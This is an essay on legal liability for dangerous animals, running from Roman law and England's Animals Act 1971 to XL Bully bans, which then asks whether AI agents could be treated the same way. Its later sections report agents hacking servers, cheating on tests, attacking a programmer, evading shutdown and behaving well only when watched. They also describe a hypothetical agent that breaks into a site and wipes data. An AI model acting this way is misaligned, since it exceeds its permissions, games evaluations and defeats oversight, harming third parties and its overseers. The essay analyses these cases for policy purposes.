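For nearly 2,500 years, lawmakers have made keepers pay for the harm their animals do, told them how to keep the animals, and sometimes ordered an animal's death. The US Congress would be doing something similar if it held AI developers responsible for what their agents do.

### Rome and the deodand

Rome's earliest code, the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC, gave people a claim if someone else's four-footed animal harmed them. The owner could pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The jurist Ulpian later explained that the animal could not have done wrong, because it lacked reason. The victim did not have to show that the owner had done wrong either.

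Noxal surrender limited what the owner could lose. If an ox worth 500 coins did 2,000 coins' worth of damage, the owner would hand over the ox instead of paying, and the victim would bear the other 1,500. That saved poor farmers from ruin, but it gave the owner of a cheap and vicious animal little reason to build a better fence. The victim had to sue whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, and got nothing if it had already died. The Romans used the same procedure for wrongs by enslaved people, who could be blamed, so it did not depend on the wrongdoer being incapable of blame.

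Later jurists allowed the claim only when a tame animal acted against the nature of its kind, as when a horse kicked someone without provocation. This excluded wild animals, which were considered savage by nature. The officials in charge of Rome's markets filled part of the gap with an edict that forbade people to keep wolves, bears, lions and certain other animals where the public commonly passed. Offenders could not hand over the animal instead of paying. In the version that survives, they owed 200 gold coins if a free person died, whatever the judge thought fair if one was injured, and double the loss for other damage.

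England had a cruder rule called the deodand. If an animal or object caused someone's death, the Crown could take it, or more often its value, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Unlike some medieval trials of animals, the rule did not treat the animal as a criminal. It gave the dead person's family no right to the money. Deodands became a serious expense once railways began killing people. In 1841 a train hit a landslip near Reading and nine people died, and a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons.

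In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand, under which owners forfeited to the Crown any animal or object that killed someone, or paid its value, even if they had been careful. In the same year it gave bereaved families a right to sue for compensation, but only if somebody had been at fault. This left families better off, but careful owners no longer had to pay anything.

### Wild animals and animals known to be dangerous

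English judges developed two routes to strict liability for animals. Under the first, anyone who kept an animal of a dangerous kind, such as a tiger or a bear, had to pay for the harm it did, however tame it seemed. The second applied to animals such as dogs, whose keeper was strictly liable only if that particular animal had a dangerous tendency and the keeper knew about it. Lawyers call this known propensity, or scienter.

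Liability by kind is easy to apply, but it applies regardless of what is known about the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran barking at some circus elephants. One of them went after it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a kind count as dangerous. A known-propensity rule avoids this result, but it requires the victim to prove what the keeper knew.

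### The Animals Act 1971 and a runaway horse

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common law rules but kept both routes to liability. Section 2(1) makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes, regardless of the keeper's care or knowledge. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. A tiger meets both conditions.

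Section 2(2) covers every other species, and makes the keeper liable only if three things are true:

- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
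- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The keeper has a defence under either route if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Trespassers generally cannot claim unless the animal was kept to guard the premises and it was unreasonable to keep it there for that purpose.

The hardest words to interpret are those at the end of (b), which the House of Lords considered in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the Devon hotel he managed when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. Nobody knows what had terrified the horse and two others in their field, but they broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and ran for about a mile. The trial judge found that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had fenced the field properly, so they were not negligent.

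The Henleys accepted that condition (a) was met and did not challenge the judge's finding on condition (c), but they disputed (b). They argued that this horse had no unusual characteristic, because horses normally bolt when something terrifies them. Mirvahedy answered that horses bolt only in particular circumstances, which is what the last words of (b) describe. The Lords agreed with Mirvahedy by three votes to two, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports, and the Henleys had to pay.

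Condition (b) still excludes some accidents. Lord Nicholls, one of the majority, gave the example, quoted in the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, but the keeper would not be strictly liable, because the injury comes from the cow's weight and cows are always heavy. It is hard to see why a person injured this way deserves less protection than one in the path of a frightened horse. The two dissenting judges also had a point, since almost anything dangerous that an animal does is normal for its species in some circumstances.

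Lord Nicholls saw policy arguments on both sides. A person who chooses to keep a horse knows the risks and perhaps should bear them. But ordinary animals are part of country life, and everybody may have to put up with some danger from them. He thought Parliament had already chosen between these positions, though it had expressed its choice badly.

The decision also weakened condition (c). According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, the Court of Appeal later held that a keeper need not know that the particular animal has behaved this way before, as long as the keeper knows that horses in general tend to do so in certain circumstances. The condition was originally a test of what the keeper knew about one animal, but it now often depends on common knowledge about the species.

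Judges have harshly criticised the drafting of section 2(2). Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI July 2021* (2021) quotes one who called it "oracular and opaque" and another who called it "grotesque". The government consulted on changing the Act in 2009 and there have been two reform bills, but none of these led to reform, according to Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* (2016).

### How other places divide the loss

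Section 22 of the American *Restatement (Third)* imposes strict liability for physical harm by wild animals, much as section 2(1) of the English Act does. For other animals, section 23 requires a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. The Henleys would probably have won under this rule, because a frightened horse that bolts is behaving as horses normally do. On knowledge, section 23 is stricter on owners than the English Act, because it covers those who had reason to know of the tendency as well as those who knew.

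Most American states have also passed statutes that drop the requirement of knowledge for dog bites. California's makes a dog's owner liable for a bite in a public place, or to someone lawfully in a private one, whether or not the dog had been vicious before. The rules elsewhere vary a good deal, even for something as ordinary as a pet dog with no history of aggression that bites an invited guest:

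| Place | Does the keeper have to pay? |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | Only if the keeper was careless, or knew that dogs tend to bite in circumstances like these, for example when defending territory |
| Scotland | Yes. The law treats every dog as likely to bite unless somebody controls it |
| France | Yes. The same rule covers wild and tame animals |
| Germany | Yes for a pet. The keeper of a working animal can escape by proving reasonable care |
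| South Africa | Usually, under a modern form of the Roman claim |
| California | Yes, if the keeper owns the dog |
| Texas | Only if the keeper was careless or knew that the dog was dangerous |

Germany's exception protects farmers and others who need animals for their living. It fits poorly with the idea that whoever profits from a danger should bear its costs, since a farmer profits from a guard dog while a family gains only company from a pet dog. But it keeps costs down for people who cannot easily do without the animal.

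South Africa's courts apply the old rule firmly. In *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), three dogs got out of a yard and attacked a passer-by so badly that he lost an arm. The owner blamed an intruder for opening the gate. The Supreme Court of Appeal still held him liable, reasoning that people who keep such dogs should bear the risk of the dogs escaping.

### Who is the keeper, and for how long?

Under the Animals Act, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, so an owner and a friend looking after it can both be keepers. If a child under 16 owns the animal, the head of the household is also a keeper. The Act makes an exception for people who take an animal in to stop it doing damage or to return it to its owner. Without that exception, anyone who caught a loose dog would become strictly liable for it.

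Under the Act, the last keeper of an animal that escapes or is abandoned stays liable until somebody else becomes its keeper. The owner of an escaped leopard therefore remains responsible even if nobody ever catches it. Ulpian had thought that if a bear ran away and hurt someone, its former owner could not be sued, because a person stops owning a wild beast when it regains its freedom. The Act's rule seems much better. Escape is the main danger of keeping a leopard, and Ulpian's rule would free the owner from responsibility once the leopard escaped. It would also encourage people to turn unwanted animals loose.

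American law has traditionally made an exception to strict liability for native animals. If a captive bobcat escapes and returns to the wild where bobcats already live, its former keeper is not strictly liable for the harm it does there. The exception makes sense because the neighbourhood already faced the danger of wild bobcats, whereas a leopard that escapes in Devon creates a new danger.

Continuing liability is of little use if nobody can trace the keeper or the keeper has nothing left to lose. In October 2011 a man in Zanesville, Ohio, opened the cages of about fifty lions, tigers, bears and other animals and then killed himself. Sheriff's deputies shot nearly all the animals. Strict liability could hardly have deterred the man. The following year Ohio began to require permits, microchips and insurance for dangerous wild animals.

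### Controlling the animal directly

Britain introduced licences for keeping dangerous wild animals in 1976. To keep a lion or a cobra, a person must have insurance and satisfy the local council that they are a suitable keeper and that the enclosure is secure. People who keep ordinary dogs have needed no licence since Great Britain abolished dog licences in 1987, though the RSPCA, the animal welfare charity, wants them back.

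The law mostly intervenes only after a dog has shown signs of trouble. Since 1871, magistrates in England and Wales have been able to order a dangerous dog's owner to control it or have it destroyed. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, it is also a crime to let any dog get dangerously out of control. When a court decides whether a dog must be destroyed, it considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour and whether the owner is a fit and proper person to have it, but it does not have to find that the dog deserves to die. Farmers can act without a court. The Animals Act protects someone who shoots a dog that is attacking livestock if there was no other reasonable way to stop it and they tell the police within 48 hours.

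The 1991 Act also bans certain types of dog, whatever the individual dog has done. It originally banned four types, of which the pit bull terrier is the best known. The government added the XL Bully, the largest kind of American bully, after a series of fatal attacks. Since February 2024 it has been a crime to own one in England and Wales without a certificate of exemption. According to the official guidance, *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, owners with a certificate must have the dog neutered, keep it securely at home, and use a lead and muzzle in public. They may not sell it or give it away.

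Owners of banned dogs also used to need insurance against injuries to other people. The government dropped this condition from July 1, 2026, because the only provider had withdrawn and nobody offered an alternative (*New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds*, 2026). Jersey, which has its own laws, did the same in November after one owner feared she would have to put her dog down because she could not get cover (Bailey, *Insurance rule scrapped after XL Bully owner feared having pet put down*, 2026). Owners are still liable for what their dogs do, but many could not pay for a child's lifelong care.

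### The "free first bite"

Growling or lunging at strangers can show that a dog is dangerous before it has bitten anyone, and in most places a careless keeper is liable even without such signs. Critics of the known-propensity rule therefore exaggerate slightly when they say that it gives every dog a free first bite. But some first attacks come without warning. In 1989 two Rottweilers that had never shown aggression killed an 11-year-old girl in Scotland. Under a pure known-propensity rule, her family would have had to prove that the keeper was careless.

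New York gave keepers unusually strong protection. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a loose breeding bull badly hurt a carpenter working in a dairy barn. The bull had never attacked anyone before, so the farmer was not strictly liable. The state's highest court held that the carpenter could not sue for ordinary negligence either, even though the farmer had not warned him about the bull. The court abandoned that restriction in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), after a dog bit a postal worker delivering a parcel. The owners said they did not know the dog was dangerous, but other postal workers said it used to bare its teeth and throw itself at the window when they came. The court also thought a jury could conclude from this that the owners must have known.

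*Flanders* was a typical dispute, except that the victim had unusually good witnesses. Most of the evidence about how a dog behaves at home comes from the people who live with it, and they have good reason to remember it as gentle. The rule also discourages keepers from finding out whether their animals are dangerous, because an owner who asks a trainer to assess a worrying dog creates a record that a future victim can use. California's statute removes both problems for bites, but it makes some blameless owners pay damages.

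### Do breed bans work?

A breed ban avoids disputes about whether an owner knew the dog was dangerous, and can in principle prevent the first bite. It works only if the banned breeds cause a large share of the harm and their owners do not get another dangerous dog instead.

*The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) examines a Danish law of June 2010 that banned the breeding, import and new ownership of thirteen breeds. Owners had to put down existing dogs of two of the breeds, and to muzzle and leash the others in public. The researchers counted all dog bites seen at the emergency department in Odense, Denmark's third-largest city, between January 2002 and June 2015, a total of 2,622.

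After the law, the average number of bites every six months fell by 15 percent, from about 103 to 87. But nearly all of the drop was in bites on private property, where the muzzle rule did not apply. Bites in public fell by only 6 percent, which could easily have been chance.

Bites might have fallen without the law. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the trend before June 2010, used it to forecast what would have happened next, and compared the forecast with the actual numbers:

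| Place of bite | Estimated effect of the law | 95 percent uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Private property | 8 percent fewer | 49 percent fewer to 56 percent more |
| Public places | 22 percent more | 36 percent fewer to 105 percent more |

Nilson and colleagues could not detect an effect of the law, which is a weaker finding than their conclusion that it seems to have had none. For private property, the interval includes both a halving of bites and a 50 percent increase. The researchers estimate that detecting a 10 percent fall would take at least 20 years of data. They also had no comparison city, and the hospital did not record breeds.

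*Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024) compares 142 postal areas between 2010 and 2015, 48 of which had breed laws. Areas with these laws had 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 people a year, and the others had 99. The result barely changed when areas with similar populations, housing and dog ownership were matched. Because it compares areas with and without breed laws, the study is better evidence against a large benefit than the Odense study. However, towns may have passed breed laws because they already had more bites, which would hide any benefit. Wyker and Gupta also work for the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity.

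Both studies count a small bite from a terrier the same as a mauling, which is perhaps their greatest weakness as evidence against bans. Most bites come from popular breeds because there are so many of them, so banning a rare breed could never reduce the total much, though it might still prevent a good number of deaths.

The best argument for the UK's XL Bully ban is that, dog for dog, XL Bullies kill far more people than other dogs do. Around half of the fatal dog attacks in the UK between 2021 and 2023 involved XL Bullies. According to Countryfile's *Two years on*, owners had registered more than 55,000 of them by the start of the ban, out of a UK dog population of perhaps 11 million. On those figures, XL Bullies were about half a percent of dogs, and each was well over a hundred times as likely to kill someone as the average other dog. The figures are rough, because many owners may not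 have registered, news reports can get the breed wrong, and there are few deaths in any year. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the difference would still be large.

Critics reply that the owner causes the danger. Mansfield (2026), in *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns*, reports criminologist Lisa Sparkes of Bangor University's argument that the law should address irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation instead of a dog's appearance. Owners who want an intimidating dog may well choose a strong breed and then treat it badly. But a bad owner can do more damage with an XL Bully than with a spaniel, so this criticism defeats the case for a ban only if the same owners switch to other powerful dogs. Some evidently could, since a smaller type, the "pocket bully", remains legal. In October 2024 one shattered a two-year-old boy's jaw in East Sussex.

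### Britain since the XL Bully ban

The number of attacks has not fallen. Fagg, Bish and Rinne, in *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'*, obtained figures from 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales for offences in which an out-of-control dog injured a person or guide dog. Forces recorded 30,276 in 2023, 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025. The increases of 3 and 5 percent were much smaller than the 21 percent rise in 2023, before the ban on ownership. The slowdown might reflect the ban, or the end of a surge in badly socialised puppies bought during the pandemic. The figures also depend on recording practice because, as Devon and Cornwall Police point out, forces do not have to record dog attacks as crimes.

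It is even harder to find out how many of these attacks involve XL Bullies. Cleveland Police recorded 376 injury offences in the first year of the ban, up from 280 the year before, and a keyword search of the notes found XL Bullies in only four. Officers do not have to record the breed, so the true number is probably higher. West Midlands Police logged 74 XL Bullies, 65 Staffordshire bull terriers and 60 German shepherds in offences involving dangerously out-of-control dogs in 2024, according to The Independent's *XL bully owner savaged in garden by dog hits out*. The ban misses most of the dogs involved. But German shepherds are almost certainly far more common than XL Bullies, so these figures suggest that an XL Bully is more likely than most dogs to be involved in such an offence.

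Deaths would be the best test of the ban, but there are too few to show much yet. The official count fell from 15 in 2023 to 8 by mid-November 2024. In Vet Times' *XL bully ban repeats past failures says leading vet*, a vet objects that this count uses the dates when inquests finished and officials issued death certificates, and that counting by date of attack shows little change. Since the ban, XL Bullies have also killed people, including one owner, in private homes, where owners do not have to muzzle them. The government's only real response to this gap has been a rule, in force since November 1, 2026, barring owners from leaving a child under 12 alone with a banned dog.

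Patrick O'Hara, who leads on dangerous dogs for the police, told The Independent that any improvement would probably take a dog's lifetime. This is plausible because the ban lets existing dogs live but prevents them from breeding. If the ban works, the effect should appear gradually as those dogs die, so the figures for its first two years are weak evidence for or against it.

The expense and the harm to dogs came sooner. Countryfile reports that the government had expected about 10,000 XL Bullies, less than a fifth of the number that owners registered. By January 2025 police had seized more than 4,500, and they expected kennels and vets' bills to reach £25 million. Police put down more than 800 dogs in the first year. The XL Bully is not a recognised breed, so officers identify one by its build and the shape of its head, and some of the dogs they destroyed may never have threatened anybody.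 If dogs are moral patients, killing such dogs is a serious harm, even though it makes no sense to call it unjust punishment.

Many critics would rather license owners. Jo-Rosie Haffenden, an animal behaviourist, told Countryfile that Britain should copy Spain, where people must show they are fit to handle a potentially dangerous dog. The evidence for licensing is also mixed. One study found that hospital admissions for dog bites in Catalonia fell by more than a third after stricter rules came in, while another found no clear effect of the same national law in Aragon. Spain's law also names particular breeds, so even in Catalonia we cannot tell whether the owner checks or the breed list made the difference.

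## How far is an AI agent like a dangerous animal?

When a bull gets loose and hurts someone, the victim can have a claim even if nobody chose the harm. The bull acted on its own and cannot be blamed, but its keeper is liable for what it did. Some lawyers would treat AI agents the same way.

The comparison is a good reply to developers who argue that they should not have to pay because they could not predict or control what their system did. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, and courts still make horse owners pay. It also matters little that nobody can see how a model reached a decision. *A realistic look at the AI myth*, from the Swiss engineering academy SATW, points out that a dog's keeper is liable for an injured jogger whatever went on in the dog's brain. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a dog is legally property even though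 it can injure people. Treating AI systems like dangerous animals therefore does not require giving them rights or duties of their own.

### From robot pets to the Animals Act

Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein unbound* reviewed several possible legal categories for AI in 1981. The best-known comparison with animals is *Robots as Animals* (2009), in which Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for "the negligent supervision of that machine", like the owner of a domestic animal. The proposal was mild, because an owner who supervised the machine carefully would pay nothing. A follow-up paper in 2010 distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested banning or restricting the dangerous ones, as some laws do with dangerous dogs. Scherer's *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016) contrasted the owner of a pet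 wolf, who is strictly liable, with the owner of an ordinary pet. Scherer returned to the subject in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

The comparison has become more popular now that AI agents do real damage. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the law could class an agent as a Pomeranian, a pit bull, a fox or a wolf, depending on how domesticated or dangerous it is. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests rewriting England's Animals Act 1971 for AI agents. In one of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to make lots of money and returns to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme and hired people online to run the meetings. The user intended no crime and so may have committed none. Under Krook's proposal, the user would be the agent's keeper, and a keeper who knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control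 of it would have to pay for the harm, even if they had been careful.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio criticized the whole comparison in 2018. They argued that an owner trains an animal that already exists in nature, whereas people create a robot entirely, write its instructions and know exactly how its circuits work. They agreed that manufacturers should be liable, but as makers of somewhat unpredictable products. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly criticizes a comparison between robots and guide dogs.

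John Danaher replied in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Many generations of breeding have made domestic animals partly human products too, and the teams that build robots do not fully understand what they build. People could also control animals much more than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law does not require farmers to control animals this way, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. If AI systems are not moral patients, that reason does not apply to them, and the law can demand much tighter control from their keepers.

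Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about complete knowledge is hard to defend now, because nobody can read in a model's weights what it will do. Their narrower point still holds. Dog owners did not invent dogs, whereas a developer made its model, can test it before it reaches the public, and can decide not to release it. This is a reason to consider treating the developer, and not only the user, as a keeper.

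### Could a class of models be a dangerous species?

The Animals Act's test for a dangerous species depends on domestication and the risk of severe damage. Domestication is a poor guide for AI. If "domesticated" means common, the test would exempt the models that most businesses use. If it means shaped by people to be useful and obedient, every AI system qualifies, because people programmed and trained each one for a task, as Lior (2020) points out in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Lior grants that an autonomous weapon is easy to call wild, but thinks the line between wild and domesticated would be arbitrary for most systems.

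The part of the test about severe damage is more useful. A legislature could list models by what they can do, for instance those able to find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and break in without human help. Krook suggests known criminal features, a lack of safeguards, or open release without proper safety testing as the signs of a dangerous species. The last two describe what people failed to do, so they would bring the question of care back into a rule meant to avoid it. A tiger belongs to a dangerous species however good its cage is. Similarly, a developer should not be able to take a model out of the dangerous class by adding safeguards that a clever user can get round.

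Another difficulty with Weinstock's four dogs and near-dogs is that the same model might resemble a Pomeranian when it suggests recipes and a wolf when a company gives it administrator passwords. An animal's species stays the same whatever work it does. It would probably be best to classify the model by what it could do with generous access, and to treat the limits on its access as part of its containment, like an animal's cage.

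If a model's class depends on tests run by its developer, the developer has a reason to test half-heartedly, because a high score would make the developer strictly liable. The computing power used in training is harder to manipulate, but it is a crude measure, like using the shape of a dog's head to identify an XL Bully. Outside testers would be better, if they get enough access to find out what a model can do.

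### What counts as knowing that an agent is dangerous?

Krook objects to the proposal because an agent may never have done anything dangerous before, so its user would not know of the danger and would not be liable. Krook is confusing the Act's two routes to liability. The keeper of a dangerous species is liable regardless of what they knew, so a clean record is irrelevant. Knowledge matters only for other species, and even then English courts accept general knowledge of how the species behaves.

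Much is known about how agents in general behave. Krook mentions an agent that hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it, though neither its instructions nor its task called for this. Another agent wrote and published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Given these cases, OpenAI's own disclosures and its rivals' test results, a leading developer could hardly deny knowing by late 2026 that agents sometimes break into computer systems.

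In America, the same evidence could help the defendant, because section 23 of the *Restatement (Third)* requires a tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. If every leading model occasionally breaks into computers, that tendency is not abnormal, and a developer could defend itself by showing that its competitors' agents are equally prone to it. A legislature that borrowed from animal law would do better to use the English condition, even though it is very badly drafted.

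A rule based on knowledge also discourages testing, by developers as well as dog owners. If a developer publishes the results of an evaluation, customers who read them also acquire knowledge. Developers might then publish long, vague warnings about everything a model could conceivably do, hoping to pass liability on to customers. Courts could prevent this by counting only fairly specific warnings. Section 23 deals with developers that avoid finding out about a danger better than the English Act does, because it also covers keepers who had reason to know of the danger, so a developer would not escape liability by skipping an obvious test.

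### Who is the keeper?

An animal's owner and whoever has possession of it can both be its keepers. With AI, control is split among at least four parties, and the split depends on whether the developer has published the weights:

| | Closed model | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains it, can monitor it and switch it off | Trains it, then loses control of the copies |
| Host | Supplies the computers | Supplies the computers, if the deployer rents them |
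| Deployer | Chooses its tools, passwords and human checks | Chooses these, and can retrain the model |
| User | Sets the task | Sets the task |

Krook treats the user as the keeper. This is right for someone who downloads a model and runs their own agent, because they are also the deployer. But a person who asks a company's agent to book a holiday cannot inspect the model, retrain it or watch what it does. They are more like a visitor taking an elephant ride than the elephant's keeper. With a closed model, the natural keepers are the developer, which owns the weights and can switch the model off, and the deployer, which decides what the agent can reach. A host that only rents out computers is more like a landlord, and should become a keeper only if it learns that it is running something dangerous and continues to do so.

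*Acting with AI* (2026) instead proposes basing liability on how a person and an agent divided the planning. The developer would be liable where the arrangement resembled hiring an independent contractor, and strict or product liability would apply where the AI was just a tool. By the paper's own account, this works best where courts can reconstruct the interaction. A keeper rule has a large practical advantage because possession is usually easier to prove than who planned what.

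### One break-in, two routes

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent, built on a closed model, to chase late deliveries. The agent works for a year without trouble. Then it can't get a delivery date from a haulier's website, so it breaks in through a flaw in the site and wipes a removals firm's bookings, which are stored on the same server. The removals firm, which has never dealt with the wholesaler or the developer, loses £400,000. The wholesaler had limited the agent's permissions and the developer had tested the model properly, so a court finds that neither was careless.

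If an AI version of the Animals Act listed this model as dangerous, the removals firm would recover the full £400,000 from the developer or the wholesaler. The clean year would not matter, just as it did not matter that the circus elephant in *Behrens* was no more dangerous than a cow. The new Act would have to count lost data as damage.

If the model was not on the list, the removals firm would have to meet the three conditions for ordinary animals. The first is met because the damage is likely to be severe if an agent gets into somebody's records and starts deleting them, even though the agent was unlikely to do this on any particular night. The second is met if agents behave this way only in particular circumstances, such as when something blocks their task, much as horses bolt when something terrifies them. The third depends on whether the defendant knew of the tendency. The developer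 had seen it in its own tests, but the wholesaler had never read the developer's safety report and did not know, so the developer alone would pay for the damage.

The removals firm would probably recover nothing under the American rule, because the tendency is common among agents and section 23 covers only physical harm. It would also lose under the English conditions if nobody had ever seen an agent behave that way, much as a dog's owner may escape liability for its first bite.

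The wholesaler's clean year is very weak evidence that its agent was safe. Suppose the model breaks into something once in every 100,000 tasks. A wholesaler that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a break-in in any year. A developer whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day would have about 100 break-ins a day to find. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but all copies of a model share the same weights, so the first harmful act by any copy should put the developer on notice about the rest. In this respect the known-propensity rule suits AI better than it suits dogs, provided that somebody notices the harmful act and reports it.

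### Feral agents and open release

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes AI agents that would be hard to fit under the Act's rule that an escaped animal's last keeper stays liable. The agents run on blockchains, which are shared records that thousands of independent computers maintain without a central operator. Each agent has its own money, earns more by trading or selling services, and pays for its own computing. If its owner dies or loses the passwords, it keeps running. If it runs out of money, it stops, but anyone can restart it by sending it more, even decades later.

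Hu and Fangting call an AI agent feral once it has no owner, like a farm cat that has gone wild. Nobody corrects it when its behaviour drifts, and the behaviour that survives is whatever earns enough to keep the agent running. It may do harm without malfunctioning, just as free-ranging cats kill at least 1.3 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting.

Most of this is openly fiction. It centres on an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then imagine how the standard could fail. In their scenarios, thieves forge a death certificate to steal a living woman's agents, the prospect of inheriting a valuable agent gives somebody a motive for murder, and an agent invents a human owner and inherits itself. But they also point to a real project, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents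 hold their own funds, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents.

Wildlife law offers several responses, including penalties for abandonment, bounties for capture and quarantine. Hu and Fangting stress that the usual last resort, killing the animal, has no equivalent on a blockchain designed so that nobody can shut anything down. This is probably too pessimistic, at least for agents that use large models. The agent's money may be out of reach, but its model needs powerful chips that somebody owns. The law could make a host the agent's keeper if the host knew the agent had no owner and continued to run it for payment. A host that isolated the agent and reported it would be exempt, like a person who catches a loose dog. This would not help where hosts cannot see what their hardware is running, which is how some of these systems are designed.

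The last-keeper rule also needs a way to pay for the damage. A dead owner's heirs may have spent the estate long before the agent does any harm, so the law would need to require a deposit or insurance from the day the agent starts. The owner must also be traceable. Untraceable agents may end up like "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten", a phrase of Jonathan Zittrain's that Krook quotes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose tying each agent to an identifiable human owner, much as a microchip ties a dog to its owner. They think it may eventually be wise to make this compulsory for capable agents.

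Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses a different remedy, letting new owners claim abandoned property when nobody can trace the old owner. People would gladly claim a feral agent that made money. But if owners were liable for an agent's future harm, nobody would claim the agents likely to cost more than they earned, which are the ones that most need a keeper.

The Act deals less well with open release than with escape. Somebody who sells a leopard stops being its keeper when the buyer takes it home. By the same reasoning, a developer would stop being responsible for each copy of its weights once somebody downloaded it. Unlike the seller, though, the developer can supply any number of copies, so an AI statute would need a separate duty for whoever releases the weights. It should also keep a developer liable after a theft, since the thief would become a keeper but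 might never be found.

The American exception for native animals, such as the escaped bobcat, suggests a sensible limit on strict liability for AI, since a newly published model adds little danger if people can already download equally capable ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a tiger, an AI agent can follow a criminal's instruction to rob a bank. A hacker can also take over an agent that belongs to someone else. This makes the keeper rule harder to apply, because neither the developer nor the deployer may have wanted or directed the harm. Animal law offers some help, since a person who sets a dog on a neighbour is liable as an attacker, whoever owns the dog. Lior would likewise hold the hacker responsible for a hacked agent, but expects that victims will rarely find the hacker. The designer or manufacturer would then have to pay, because an ordinary owner can do little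 to prevent hacking.

A court can stop a dangerous dog from biting again by ordering it destroyed, but shutting down one AI agent leaves others running on the same weights. Deleting every copy of a popular model would disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. The known-propensity rule is also harder to apply to AI, because a developer could retrain its model the day after an incident and argue that the incident says nothing about how the new version will behave. Courts should probably presume that the dangerous tendency remains until the developer shows that it has gone.

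A tiger may test its fence, but it does not work out when its keeper is watching, as some AI agents may be able to. At OpenAI, agents were back on the internet within days of the security team's attempt to shut them out. *How to Count AIs* treats it as a basic fact that people cannot perfectly monitor or control their agents. An agent that behaves well only when watched would weaken the known-propensity rule most, because that rule relies on past behaviour as a sign of danger. It would also make enclosures less reliable, which would weaken any licence that depends on a secure one. Liability by kind would still work, because the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even for an escape that nobody could have prevented.

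Liability by kind is hard to apply to AI because AI changes so quickly. Tigers are much as they were in 1971, so Parliament could write a rule for them and leave it alone, but a list of dangerous models would be out of date within months. People also learned what tigers do over a very long time, whereas developers study a new model for a few months at most before releasing it. A statute could instead describe the dangerous ability and leave a regulator to decide which models have it. That would keep the rule up to date, though developers would be less sure whether it covered their models.

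### Employees instead of animals

Lior thinks an AI agent is more like an employee. Under the rule of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Animals have needs and purposes of their own, but people make AI systems to carry out tasks. Lior therefore sees the danger as excessive loyalty to the task. For example, a humanoid robot told to touch its left ear with its right hand tried to reach the ear through its head.

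This comparison makes the wholesaler's case much simpler. A human employee who broke into the haulier's website to get a delivery date would have been trying to do the job, so the wholesaler would have to pay for the lost bookings. The removals firm would not need to show that the model belonged to a dangerous class, or that anybody knew of its habits. Lior also dismisses the distinction between wild and domestic animals because both lead to strict liability, but in the wholesaler's case that distinction determined whether a company that knew nothing of the danger had to pay.

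The employee comparison also has a weakness, because employers are not normally liable for what an employee does for purely personal reasons. Lior argues that this exception can never apply to AI, because an AI system has no life outside its work. That was reasonable in 2020, but the agent that mined cryptocurrency was doing nothing for Alibaba, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test OpenAI had set them. A court that applied the ordinary exception might excuse the company in exactly the cases where its agent was most out of control. A statute could abolish the exception for AI, but that would in effect make deployers strictly liable. Lior would have little objection, and recommends strict liability even to readers who reject the employee comparison.

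The employer can also be hard to identify. Lior would decide case by case, choosing whoever was best able to supervise and direct the agent. If a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park, the centre would normally pay, because it sets the robot's route and can watch it. If the designer knew of a fault and had not updated the software, both would be liable. Lior opposes naming the responsible party in advance by statute. Deciding case by case is flexible, but companies will find it harder to buy the right insurance if they learn only after an accident which of them counts as the employer.

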